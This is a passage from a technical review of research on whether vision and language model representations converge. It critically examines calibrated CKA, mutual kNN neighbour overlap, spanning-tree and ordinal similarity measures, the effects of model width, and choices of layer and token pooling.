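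Calibration could hardly have removed the trend in mutual kNN scores. The chance level is about 0.01 for every pair of models, so calibration subtracts nearly the same amount from each score and rescales them all by nearly the same factor, which barely changes the Pearson correlation. The result confirms that chance overlap doesn't produce the trend, but it can't show whether the trend comes from capability or from something else that grows with model size.

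### Twelve language models

Gröger and colleagues write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, though, and whether it differs reliably from zero depends on how many independent observations lie behind it. The usual interval for a correlation $r$ over $N$ observations is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}\right)$$

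With $N=204$, the interval for 0.45 runs from 0.33 to 0.55, which would be good evidence of a remaining trend if the pairs were independent. But each of the 12 language models in the capability ranking appears in 17 pairs. With $N=12$, the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.81. Even 12 overstates the number of independent observations, because the models come from three families, and models within a family share much besides their size.

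The data are therefore consistent with anything from no trend in global similarity to a fairly strong one. The trend in mutual kNN is clearly above zero, but its interval overlaps with the one for calibrated CKA. This overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both correlations come from the same models. A proper test would compare the two scores model by model, for example by resampling the language models and recomputing both correlations each time.

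Debiased CKA removes the effect of width algebraically, and in the simulations it closely matched calibrated CKA. On the real models, three scores meant to measure global similarity without the inflation from width gave different correlations with capability. The correlation was 0.65 for debiased CKA before calibration (interval 0.12 to 0.89), 0.45 for calibrated linear CKA, and −0.01 for debiased CKA after calibration.

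Debiased CKA already averages zero for unrelated representations, so calibration mainly has to correct for the search over layers. That correction should change only slowly with depth, so a fall from 0.65 to −0.01 is surprising, and the paper doesn't explain it. Until someone does, the size of the remaining global trend depends on which correction the reader chooses.

### The Aristotelian hypothesis

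Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are "converging to shared local neighborhood relationships", which their project page describes as growing agreement on "who is near whom". They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, whose *Categories* discusses how things relate to one another.

They present the Aristotelian hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because representations that match exactly also have the same nearest neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold, because two representations can share neighbours and still differ in overall shape.

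The implication holds for exact matches but can fail for partial ones. Suppose 1,000 items form two distant groups of 500, and two models agree on the groups but arrange the items inside them at random. Linear CKA will be close to 1, because the gap between the groups is much larger than the distances within them. Mutual kNN with $k=10$ will be about 10/499, or 0.02. Two models can therefore become more alike globally without agreeing on any more neighbours, so global and local convergence need separate evidence.

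The new Aristotelian hypothesis is at least more precise than the Platonic one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its proponents specify which differences between representations don't count. Under the Aristotelian hypothesis, differences that leave the neighbour lists unchanged don't count.

It also includes a negative claim, that models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. The evidence comes from CKA with an RBF kernel, where the similarity of two items a distance $D$ apart is

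$$e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}$$

A small bandwidth $\sigma$ restricts the comparison to very close items. At $\sigma=0.1$, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were near zero, and most pairs of models did no better than chance. Gröger and colleagues take this to mean that the models disagree about local distances.

A bandwidth of 0.1 may leave almost nothing to compare. Items 0.3 apart have a similarity of 0.01, and items 1 apart have a similarity of about $10^{-22}$. If the vectors have length one, as in the original protocol, perpendicular vectors are 1.41 apart. Except for near-duplicates, each item is then similar only to itself, so any two models would have nearly identical similarity tables, and shuffling would barely change the score. One would therefore expect a calibrated score of zero whether or not the models agree on distances.

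The wider bandwidths are more informative. At a bandwidth of 0.5, calibrated alignment was above chance and rose with model size, then levelled off and dipped slightly for the largest models. At 2 and 5, it was also above chance and levelled off with scale. So models share some information about distances, but there is little sign that the largest ones share more. Mutual kNN at $k=100$ also levelled off among larger models, even in the raw scores, so agreement grows most steadily for the very closest items.

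### The same test on video

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same language models with 1,024 videos and their captions. The main video encoders were four sizes of VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a clip. The team used versions further trained on Kinetics, a collection of clips labelled with human actions.

Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with model size. Mutual kNN rose with language-model capability for the two larger video encoders but not for the two smaller ones. The authors suggest that if a weak video encoder represents clips poorly, a better language model cannot align with it any more closely.

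The replication makes it less likely that the result is specific to Wikipedia pictures. It doesn't add any language models, so it can't reduce the uncertainty from having only 12.

### Why width raises CKA

Gröger and colleagues attribute most of the rise in uncorrected CKA to chance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives a different explanation, in which wider models really represent things more alike.

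They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents an object by adding up directions that stand for its attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge might combine a direction for "tourist attraction" with one for "transport infrastructure". There are far more attributes than dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular, and attributes interfere with one another. In this account, the similarity of two objects is the sum of three parts:

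$$\text{similarity}=\text{shared attributes}+\text{interference}+\text{noise}$$

The shared attributes are the same for every model, but interference depends on how each model happens to lay out its directions. Wider models have more room to keep directions apart, so their similarities are all closer to the part that comes from the shared attributes.

A simplified version shows how large the effect could be. Suppose objects vary in $m$ independent attributes of equal importance, and each model gives every attribute a random direction in $d$ dimensions. Let $G^A$ and $G^B$ be the two models' tables of inner products between attribute directions. Each has ones on its diagonal and accidental overlaps of about $1/\sqrt d$ elsewhere. With unlimited data and no noise,

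$$\text{CKA}_{\text{true}}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}G^A_{ab}G^B_{ab}}{\lVert G^A\rVert_F\,\lVert G^B\rVert_F}\approx\frac{m}{m+m^2/d}=\frac{d}{m+d}$$

The accidental overlaps of the two models cancel in the numerator, leaving only the $m$ terms equal to one, but they can't cancel in the denominator because they are squared there. With 4,096 attributes, true CKA would rise from 0.16 at width 768 to 0.50 at width 4,096.

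This formula has the same form as the chance level for random features, $d/(n+d)$, with the number of attributes $m$ in place of the number of items $n$. A plot of raw CKA against width therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Shuffling the pairs can distinguish them because it destroys agreement about attributes but leaves chance similarity in place, so the calibrated score would keep the whole rise from 0.16 to 0.50. Using more items would also help, because chance similarity shrinks as $n$ grows and real similarity doesn't.

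If reduced interference explained most of the rise in CKA, the correlation between CKA and capability should have stayed high after calibration, but it fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Chance probably explains a large part of the original trend, and interference could explain some of what remains. Correlations don't measure how much each contributes, so estimating that would require comparing how many points the raw and calibrated scores gain with width.

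Bangachev and colleagues object that random numbers are a poor guide to trained networks, whose features are highly structured. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test on real vision transformers largely overcomes this objection, because the chance level of CKA also rose with width in that test. Shared attributes can't explain this rise, because shuffling removes the correspondence between the images.

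The DINOv2 models in that test differ in depth as well as width, although Gröger and colleagues say that the models within each family differ only in width. Bangachev and colleagues list the Base version as having 12 layers, 86 million parameters and a width of 768, and the Large version as having 24 layers, 300 million parameters and a width of 1,024. The test is good evidence that the chance level is higher for larger trained models, but weaker evidence that width alone raises it.

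For their own explanation, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of 30 models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each representation from a few of them. On three datasets of captioned images, the average overlap between dictionary directions fell as width increased. The plotted values for one dataset are roughly 0.02 to 0.04.

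Random directions would behave in much the same way. Their average overlap at width $d$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi d}$, which is 0.035 at width 512 and 0.014 at width 3,072. The measurement is consistent with less interference in wider models, but it doesn't show that the models have learned to pack attributes efficiently, or that less interference makes them more alike. A direct test would change the interference while holding the rest of the model fixed.

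The paper also proves that when interference and noise are small enough, the number of shared attributes nearly determines an object's close neighbours. The proof's bound on interference is at least the number of active attributes times the largest overlap, and it must be no more than 1. The paper's dictionaries don't meet this condition. With 128 active attributes, even the average overlap of 0.02 puts the bound above 2.5. Interference is usually much smaller than this worst case, because positive and negative overlaps cancel, so the account may still be right where the theorem doesn't apply.

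They also argue that the explanation based on random features is ruled out because the raw embeddings of wider models are no closer to perpendicular than those of narrower ones. But raw embeddings often share a large common component, which keeps their inner products high. CKA subtracts the average before comparing embeddings, so the relevant test would use centred embeddings.

If Bangachev and colleagues are right, less interference should also make neighbour lists more accurate. Some of the remaining trend in mutual kNN could then be a real effect of width, which calibration would not and should not remove.

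### Separating size from training

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in several ways. In a standard transformer, the number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables is about 12 times the depth times the square of the width, so doubling the width quadruples that number. Training compute is about six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. Developers often train their larger models on more text. The table shows this pattern in four of the models used by Bangachev and colleagues, with compute estimated from the formula above in the last column.

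| Model | Width | Depth | Parameters | Text tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,152 | 26 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 32 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 28 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 36 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |

The larger Gemma model has four times as many parameters as the smaller one and was trained on twice as much text, using eight times the compute. If it aligns better with a vision model, we can't tell which of these differences is responsible. The two Qwen models were trained on the same amount of text, so the amount of text can't explain a difference in their alignment, but width, depth, parameters and compute still could.

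A partial correlation is one way to separate these factors statistically. It measures the relationship between alignment $a$ and capability $c$ after removing what width $w$ predicts about each:

$$r_{ac\cdot w}=\frac{r_{ac}-r_{aw}r_{cw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{aw}^2)(1-r_{cw}^2)}}$$

Suppose alignment correlates at 0.85 with both capability and width, and capability and width correlate at 0.9 with each other. These values are invented but plausible for the original models. The partial correlation between alignment and capability, controlling for width, is then 0.37, and with 12 models its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.79. The original set of language models is too small for this method to show whether alignment is related to capability independently of width.

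Bangachev and colleagues applied a related method to more models, fitting a regression to all 435 pairs of their 30 models to predict alignment from model size, depth, width, amount of training data, release year and modality. For each numerical property, they entered the pair's lower and higher values as separate predictors. Alignment increased with the size of the smaller training set in each pair and with the release year of the older model. The pattern held across datasets and several similarity measures.

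The authors read this as evidence that more data makes representations less noisy, but their regression can't isolate the effect of data very well. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients and tends to spread effects across correlated predictors. Most text models in the set were trained without images, so the lower image count in a pair is often zero because one model is text-only. The counts also seem to mix units. DINOv2's figure of 142 million matches the number of images in its training set, while the 400 billion for one MAE model appears to count every patch of every image each time the image was used in training.

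*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) controls for width more directly, in astronomy. It estimates the effect of parameter count while controlling for width, model family and the source sky survey. For the highest alignment score, the coefficient on the logarithm of parameter count was −0.0028 (p = 0.09). None of the six outcomes passed both tests for an effect. These results are evidence against a large effect of size in that domain, but weaker evidence of no effect, because width and parameter count rise together within a family and leave little independent variation to measure.

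Comparing models of the same width avoids some of this difficulty. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B have the same width and about the same number of parameters, but Qwen was trained on nine times as much text. A difference in alignment between them couldn't come from width, but it could come from the quality of the text, the training recipe or the images in Gemma's training data.

In the video experiment, Gröger and colleagues tested VideoMAE with and without the extra training on Kinetics, which does not change the encoder's size. Neighbour alignment with language models was higher with the extra training, so training can raise alignment without any increase in size. However, the extra training used action labels, which may have taught the encoder categories that people name in words.

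Researchers can also equalise width after training by compressing every representation to the same number of dimensions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that alignment between vision and language models survives a substantial reduction in dimensions. High neighbour overlap therefore doesn't require a wide representation when it is measured. But compression can't undo whatever a model learned because it was wide, so this only tests how width affects the measurement.

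Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of training, would hold width, depth and parameter count constant. If calibrated alignment with a fixed vision model rose from one checkpoint to the next, size couldn't be the reason. Gröger and colleagues cite work by Raugel and colleagues that examined model size, training duration and data in comparisons between vision models and brains. The same approach would suit image-text alignment. Checkpoints alone can't separate the effects of data and compute, because a model that has trained for longer has usually seen more text. To separate them, a researcher could train two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on fresh text and the other on repeated passes through a smaller collection.

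## Changing the similarity measure: neighbours, distances and global structure

After calibration, the trend in mutual kNN survived, but most of the trend in CKA disappeared. The Aristotelian hypothesis treats this as a contrast between local and global similarity, but the measures differ in two ways. Mutual kNN compares only each item's nearest neighbours and ignores how far away they are, while CKA uses the numerical similarities between all pairs of items. Either difference could explain the result.

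You and colleagues separate the two differences with a two-by-two design.

| | Which items are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual kNN | Mutual kNN, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Overlap between spanning trees | Tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

The researchers kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, the same 204 pairs of models and the same search for the best pair of layers. They calibrated every score with 500 shuffles.

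### Overlap between spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items into one network. One way to build it is to go through the pairs of items from closest to farthest, linking each pair that isn't already connected through other items. Joining $n$ items takes $n-1$ links.

This example uses five items from the worked example in the first section, in the same positions. In the image model, the dog is at 0, the wolf at 1, the cat at 3, the lorry at 12 and the car at 14. In the language model, the wolf is at 0, the dog at 4, the cat at 5, the car at 12 and the lorry at 13. For the image model, the procedure adds dog–wolf, wolf–cat and lorry–car, skips dog–cat because those two are already connected through the wolf, and finally adds cat–lorry. The table shows both trees and the length of each link.

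| Link | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 1 | 4 |
| Wolf–cat | 2 | not in tree |
| Dog–cat | not in tree | 1 |
| Lorry–car | 2 | 1 |
| Cat–lorry | 9 | not in tree |
| Cat–car | not in tree | 7 |

The overlap score is the share of links that the two trees $T_A$ and $T_B$ have in common:

$$\text{tree overlap}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{n-1}$$

Here the measure equals 2/4, or 0.5. You et al. call it $H_0$ skeleton overlap because the same links appear in persistent homology, a branch of topology that tracks how separate points merge into groups as a distance threshold rises.

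For unrelated models, the chance baseline is $2/n$, since a tree contains $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible links. With 1,024 items, two unrelated trees share about two of their 1,023 links.

All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance on both mutual kNN and tree overlap. This is easy to achieve, as about six shared links would be enough for a single pair of layers. More importantly, tree overlap generally rose with model size within each family, as mutual kNN did. Across the 204 pairs, the two calibrated scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related at both the local and the global scale.

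### How global the tree is

A correlation of 0.968 could also mean that the two scores measure nearly the same thing. The tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour. If the wolf is the closest item to the dog, for example, all the dog's other links are longer. The dog is therefore still unconnected when the procedure reaches the link between them, and the procedure must add it.

Two items share such a link if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so $n$ items produce at least $n/2$ different links of this kind. With 1,024 items, at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links join an item to its nearest neighbour. For points scattered at random over a plane, about 69 per cent of the links do. In the five-item example, three of the four links in each model are of this kind, including the two that appear in both models. The only link between the animals and the vehicles differs between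 the models, so the score of 0.5 comes entirely from local links.

In an appendix, You and colleagues define "global" to mean that the tree's links together connect the whole sample, not that any one link is long or that the tree captures the full layout. They illustrate this with two dense clusters far apart. A graph of nearest neighbours can leave the clusters unconnected, but the tree must include a link between them. That single link makes up 1/1,023 of the score. For a different analysis, they also linked every item to its 30 nearest neighbours, and the resulting graph was connected in every layer of every model. At least at that neighbourhood size, the real data contain no isolated clusters for the tree to connect.

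Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, describe a rearrangement that makes a good test. Three tight clusters are the same size. The third starts near the first and far from the second, then moves as a block to the second cluster's side. Although a third of the items have moved, mutual kNN between the old and new layouts is exactly 1 as long as $k$ is smaller than a cluster, because every item keeps the same $k$ nearest neighbours. Only one link in the spanning tree changes, with the third cluster now joined to the second instead of the first. With 1,023 items, tree overlap would be 0.999.

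The tree results are therefore good evidence that models share close links, which mutual kNN had already shown, but weak evidence that they share an overall layout. A more direct test of the layout would score only the tree links that lie outside both models' lists of ten neighbours.

### Comparing the order of distances

Soares and colleagues propose measures that use the order of distances but not their size. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) picks three items at random and asks whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. The score is the probability that both models give the same answer:

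$$\text{TSI}=P\left(\operatorname{sign}(D^A_{ij}-D^A_{il})=\operatorname{sign}(D^B_{ij}-D^B_{il})\right)$$

The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) measures how often two models agree on whether the first two of four items are closer together than the last two. Unrelated models agree half the time on either triplets or quadruplets, so the chance baseline is 0.5 regardless of model width or the number of items, provided ties are rare. In the five-item example, the two models agree on 23 of the 30 triplets, a TSI of 0.77.

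Soares and colleagues prove that TSI equals 1 exactly when mutual kNN equals 1 for every $k$ from 1 to $n-2$. Below 1, the two can differ widely. In a gallery of 1,024 items, the chance that a random triplet compares two of the first item's ten nearest neighbours is about one in 11,600. Nearly all triplets compare items farther away, so TSI mostly reflects the coarse layout. In the three-cluster rearrangement, every triplet with one item from each cluster changes which of the other two items is closer to the first, so TSI is at most 0.78.

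QSI also compares distances that have no item in common. For example, four points might lie on a line at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, with $D$ very large. If the last point moves to $D+1$, every point still ranks the others in the same order, so TSI is 1. But the last two points used to be farther apart than the first two, and now the two gaps are equal, and QSI falls to 1/3.

These indices fit the global, relational cell of the two-by-two table better than the spanning tree does. RSA belongs near them when it uses Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the ranking of distances. You and colleagues, however, list RSA among the measures that depend on numerical values.

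The image-text evidence from the ordinal indices is limited so far. Soares and colleagues took three CLIP models, with ImageNet accuracies of 63.3, 68.1 and 75.4 per cent, and compared their representations of the photographs with those of the matching labels, written as "A photo of" followed by the label. TSI and QSI rose from each model to the next, while CKA fell between the second and the third. The researchers link this fall to the increase in width from 512 to 768, but the chance inflation described earlier would raise CKA. They explain the scale with an example score of 0.57, which means that 57 per cent of comparisons come out the same way. Rescaled so that chance is zero, this score is 0.14. Because CLIP learns from matched pictures and captions, its results provide little evidence about models that trained separately.

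Running TSI on the original 204 pairs would be a better test of global convergence and would require little computation. The paper's error bound implies that about 18,000 random triplets give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95 per cent probability, regardless of the gallery's size.

The ordinal indices also resist outliers. When Soares and colleagues moved 2 per cent of the items far away, TSI stayed at about 0.94 or higher, while mutual kNN fell almost to zero. In the wolf example, moving one item a long way left mutual kNN unchanged, but here they found neighbours by inner product, which makes a very long vector a neighbour of almost every other item. Scaling vectors to length one, as Huh and colleagues did, prevents this.

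### Requiring distances to agree

For the right-hand column of their table, You and colleagues keep the same neighbours and tree links and check whether the two models also agree on their lengths. They first divide each model's distances by their 90th percentile to put them on a common scale. Each link that the models share then gets a weight:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log\tilde D^A_{ij}-\log\tilde D^B_{ij}|}{\tau}\right)$$

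Here $\tilde D$ is the rescaled distance and $\tau$ is the tolerance. If the larger of the two distances is $r$ times the smaller, the weight is $r^{-1/\tau}$. The scores sum these weights instead of counting every shared link as 1, so a very large $\tau$ recovers the original measures.

The next table shows the weight for a mismatch of 10 per cent, the average calibrated alignment left at each tolerance, and the share of the 204 pairs that remained significant.

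| Tolerance τ | Weight at 10% mismatch | Alignment left, local | Alignment left, global | Significant, local | Significant, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.001 | about 0 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 100% | 85.3% |
| 0.0001 | about 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 89.7% | 40.2% |

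As the tolerance decreases to 0.01, the local and global scores fall by almost the same amount. You et al. infer that whether a measure requires distances to agree matters much more than whether it is local or global. But the tree is so local that the two scores could hardly have differed much.

The fall to under 6 per cent reflects an extremely strict tolerance of 0.01, at which even a 1 per cent mismatch in distance cuts the weight to 0.37. The top of the table gives a better idea of the size of the disagreement. At $\tau=1$ the weight is $1/r$, so keeping 85.6 per cent of the alignment implies that when an image model and a language model share a neighbour, their distances to it typically differ by a factor of about 1.17. This estimate ignores small effects from calibration and from choosing different layers.

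How impressive that is depends on how much neighbour distances vary. If nearly all near neighbours lie at about 0.7 on the rescaled axis in both models, any two of them will match to within 17 per cent. Keeping the shared neighbours and shuffling the distances among them would test this. The calibration shuffles the items instead, which destroys both the shared neighbours and any agreement on distance.

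For the same reason, significant results at the strictest settings are not evidence that distances match. When the tolerance is far below the typical mismatch, a link counts only if its distances happen to coincide. Models that share more neighbours have more of these coincidences, so they can beat the shuffled scores even if their distances don't agree. The local score also uses 10,240 neighbour entries, while the global score uses the tree's 1,023 links. With about a tenth as many chances for a coincidence, the global score would lose significance sooner as the tolerance shrinks, even if distances agreed equally well at both scales.

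The weakening does not depend on the details of the method. Rescaling by the 50th, 75th or 95th percentile gave nearly the same curves. Replacing distances with cosine similarities left 4.7 per cent of local alignment and 5.6 per cent of global alignment at $\tau=0.01$. Using a Riemannian distance, which measures the gap between two items relative to how widely their neighbours spread in that direction, left 3.2 and 3.0 per cent. In a repeat with 143 pairs of visual and language models on videos and their captions, the figures were 3.7 and 4.2 per cent.

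### Whether the trend flattens

A stricter rule has to lower the scores, so it is more informative to test whether alignment still rises with model size. You et al. held the vision model fixed and computed the rank correlation between size and alignment within each family of language models. They did the same for vision models, holding the language model fixed. These are the average correlations.

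| Tolerance τ | Language size, local | Language size, global | Vision size, local | Vision size, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.36 | −0.17 |

To test the decline, they reassigned the size labels within each family in every possible way, 17,280 for the language models and 124,416 for the vision models. Each reassignment applied to all comparisons at once, so repeated appearances of the same model don't count as independent evidence. The drop between $\tau=1$ and $\tau=0.0001$ was significant in all four columns after correction for multiple tests, with adjusted p-values of 0.016 in three and 0.00006 for vision size at the global scale. The downward slope across all five tolerances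 was also significant in every column.

Shrinking all scores by the same factor would leave a rank correlation unchanged, as the paper notes. But a strict tolerance also makes the scores noisier, because fewer links contribute, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. We therefore can't tell from the bottom rows whether the trend really disappeared or the scores just became less precise.

Noise is a less likely explanation at $\tau=0.1$, where more than a third of the alignment remains. There the correlation with language-model size has fallen from 0.91 to 0.38 locally, while the correlation with vision-model size has barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.71. Larger language models share more neighbours with vision models, but their agreement on distances doesn't improve as consistently. The trend with vision-model size mostly remains when distances must also match moderately well.

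The weighted scores are better evidence about local distances than the small-bandwidth CKA result in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, because they keep the neighbours fixed and vary only how closely the distances must match. CKNNA kept its trend in that study even though it uses similarity values. It multiplies the two models' similarities and adds no separate penalty for a mismatch, so a pair with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 contributes 0.54, while a pair with 0.75 in both models contributes about 0.56. CKNNA can therefore closely follow the number of shared neighbours even when the models disagree about distance.

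### Shared attributes as an explanation

The account of attributes, interference and noise from Bangachev and colleagues also offers a reason why models might share neighbours and still differ in distances. Written out for an object $X$, it is:

$$f(X)=A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X))+\eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every model. It is sparse because each object has only a few of the many possible attributes. $M(X)$ gives the weight that a particular model puts on each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of $A$ are the model's directions for the attributes, and $\eta$ is noise.

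A numerical example illustrates their proposition that shared attributes nearly determine close neighbours. Suppose each object has 100 equally weighted attributes, and that interference between directions and noise together change any similarity by at most 0.1. In every model, two objects that share 40 attributes then have a similarity between 0.3 and 0.5, while two that share fewer than 20 have a similarity below 0.3. If a neighbourhood includes all pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3, every model that meets these conditions will place the first pair inside it and the second pair outside. Pairs that share between 20 and 40 attributes could fall on either side.

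According to the paper, global geometry may still differ because models have different weights, directions and noise. But these differences also make neighbourhoods less consistent between models. In the example, the similarity of any pair differs by at most 0.2 between two models, so the conditions that preserve neighbourhoods also keep distances roughly similar. The proposition explains approximate agreement on both, but not why agreement on neighbours should grow with scale while agreement on distances does not. It also concerns all objects above a similarity threshold, whereas mutual kNN compares lists of fixed length, and many objects with nearly equal similarities may be candidates for the last places.

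The experiments test the account with the team's sparse autoencoders, which recover something like each model's list of attributes. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and used 32 of them to describe an item for text models, 64 for multimodal models and 128 for image models. On captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, the researchers compared mutual kNN between these sparse descriptions with mutual kNN between the original representations, averaging over ten samples of 1,000 items.

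With $k=10$, the sparse descriptions were usually more alike than the original representations, especially across modalities, and the few exceptions were mostly pairs within one modality. Image models trained by filling in masked patches, which normally align poorly with others, now aligned about as well as many of the other models. This is what one would expect if the attributes are shared and the rest of each representation is specific to its model. But some of the gain may come simply from subtracting the average representation at the start of training and discarding features that are active on more than 10 per cent of items. In a separate experiment, subtracting the average and rescaling was enough to raise alignment for all pairs of models, so centred representations would be a fairer baseline.

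A second test matched the features of two models one to one and measured how strongly the activations of matched features correlated across the same items. The correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the level for shuffled items. That rules out independence, but with so many items even a modest correlation could be that far above chance.

With $k=100$, the sparse descriptions were consistently less alike across models than the originals. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to the local nature of convergence, since 100 neighbours out of 1,000 reflect much of the global layout. The sparse format could also produce this result. Two captions described by 32 features each, drawn at random from 16,384, would share 0.06 features on average. Real captions overlap more, but many pairs may still have no feature in common and so a similarity of exactly zero. If fewer than 100 others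 share a feature with an item, the remaining places on its list of neighbours are arbitrary and will differ between two models even if their original representations agree.

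## Layer choice, token pooling and preprocessing

Before computing an alignment score, a researcher has to turn each picture and each caption into a single vector. A language model with 32 layers produces 640 vectors for a 20-token caption, and an image model produces one for every patch at every layer. Choosing among these vectors, averaging them and rescaling them can all change an item's nearest neighbours.

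### Which layers to compare

The original protocol compares every pair of layers and keeps the best score. Using only the last layer of each model would be simpler but risky with language models, whose last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Two captions that are likely to continue in the same way could be close together in that layer even if they describe different things.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare language models with brain scans. It cites Skean and colleagues, who found that intermediate layers consistently outperform final ones across many tasks and model sizes. It also describes a study in which intermediate layers build higher-dimensional representations. Because higher dimensionality can inflate uncorrected CKA, part of an apparent advantage for intermediate layers could be chance similarity.

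*With Limited Data for Multimodal Alignment, Let the STRUCTURE Guide You* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the calibration method, lists the best-matching layers for several pairs of models. By mutual kNN, layer 25 of 32 in Llama3-8B best matched layer 36 of 40 in a large vision transformer. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the best match to the same vision transformer was layer 29 of 40. RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, matched best at its last layer.

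Researchers can also fix the depth in advance. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scales layer depth from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer), so that researchers can compare models with different numbers of layers at the same relative depth. For the Llama models, comparing layers at the same relative depth would miss the best match, which is between a layer about three-quarters of the way through the language model and one about nine-tenths of the way through the vision model.

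Bangachev and colleagues use the middle layer of every language model to avoid searching over layers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* and report that their own comparison of layers supported the choice. Fixing the layer avoids selecting one that scored well by chance, but it lowers the score of any model whose best layer isn't the middle one.

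The best depth also depends on the other model in the pair. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* maps mutual kNN for every combination of layers. Alignment between a generative language model and an embedding model, which is trained to summarise a text in one vector, was concentrated in early to intermediate layers. Alignment between two generative models often peaked in later layers.

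Researchers can also combine layers. Huh and colleagues included a version that joins the vectors from different layers end to end. The inner product of two joined vectors is the sum of the inner products at each layer, so layers with longer vectors count for more unless the researcher rescales the vectors first. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* tests averaging across layers instead. For Qwen3-14B and the vision model DINOv2, the average scored about as well as the best single layer but no better. Averaging could therefore replace the search for the best layer, at least for this pair of models.

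### Choosing layers on separate items

Shuffling is one way to correct for the search over layers. Another is to choose the layers using half of the items and compute the score on the other half. Repeating this with the halves swapped and averaging the two scores uses all the data.

With mutual kNN, splitting the data also shrinks the gallery. Going from 1,024 items to 512 while keeping $k=10$ doubles the chance level from 0.0098 to 0.0196. To avoid this, the researcher could halve $k$, or keep all 1,024 items in the gallery and split only the queries, which are the items whose neighbour lists count towards the score.

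*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) follows this approach in comparing vision models with brain and behavioural data. It splits each dataset into two sets of different stimuli, picks the layer with the highest average RSA on one set and reports that layer's score on the other. Sun and colleagues did something similar with medical scans and written reports, choosing their models and layers on validation patients and testing on 3,002 other scans, but they measured accuracy in recognising medical findings rather than alignment.

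The studies that re-scored the original 204 image-text pairs chose layers and computed scores on the same items, and relied on shuffling to correct for the layer search. Koepke and colleagues chose layers using the 1,024 Wikipedia items and reused those layers with larger galleries. This wasn't an independent test, because the queries were still the same 1,024 items. However, when Koepke and colleagues repeated the search at six gallery sizes up to a million items, alignment changed with gallery size in the same way.

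*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) picks the layer pair with the highest calibrated score. Searching across layer pairs still inflates the score somewhat, though probably very little for mutual kNN.

### From many tokens to one vector

Most of the language models in these studies are causal, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the caption "a lorry parked beside a dog", the vector for "lorry" contains nothing about the dog. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole caption, but the model uses that vector to predict what comes next, so two captions might be neighbours just because both end in a date. Averaging over tokens reduces this effect but also mixes in vectors computed from only part of the caption.

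In the original study, the last token worked only when the caption was inside a prompt. Consistent with this, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* found that when Qwen3-14B was prompted to imagine the scene in the caption, the later prompt tokens aligned with DINOv2 about as well as the average over the prompt did. A prompt may concentrate the caption's meaning in the final tokens, which would make averaging unnecessary.

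The same paper has the model continue the prompt for 128 tokens and averages their vectors. On 1,024 Wikipedia items, debiased CKA with DINOv2 was 0.410 for generated tokens and 0.184 for prompt tokens. No single generated token's vector scored as high as the average, and the results hardly varied across five random seeds.

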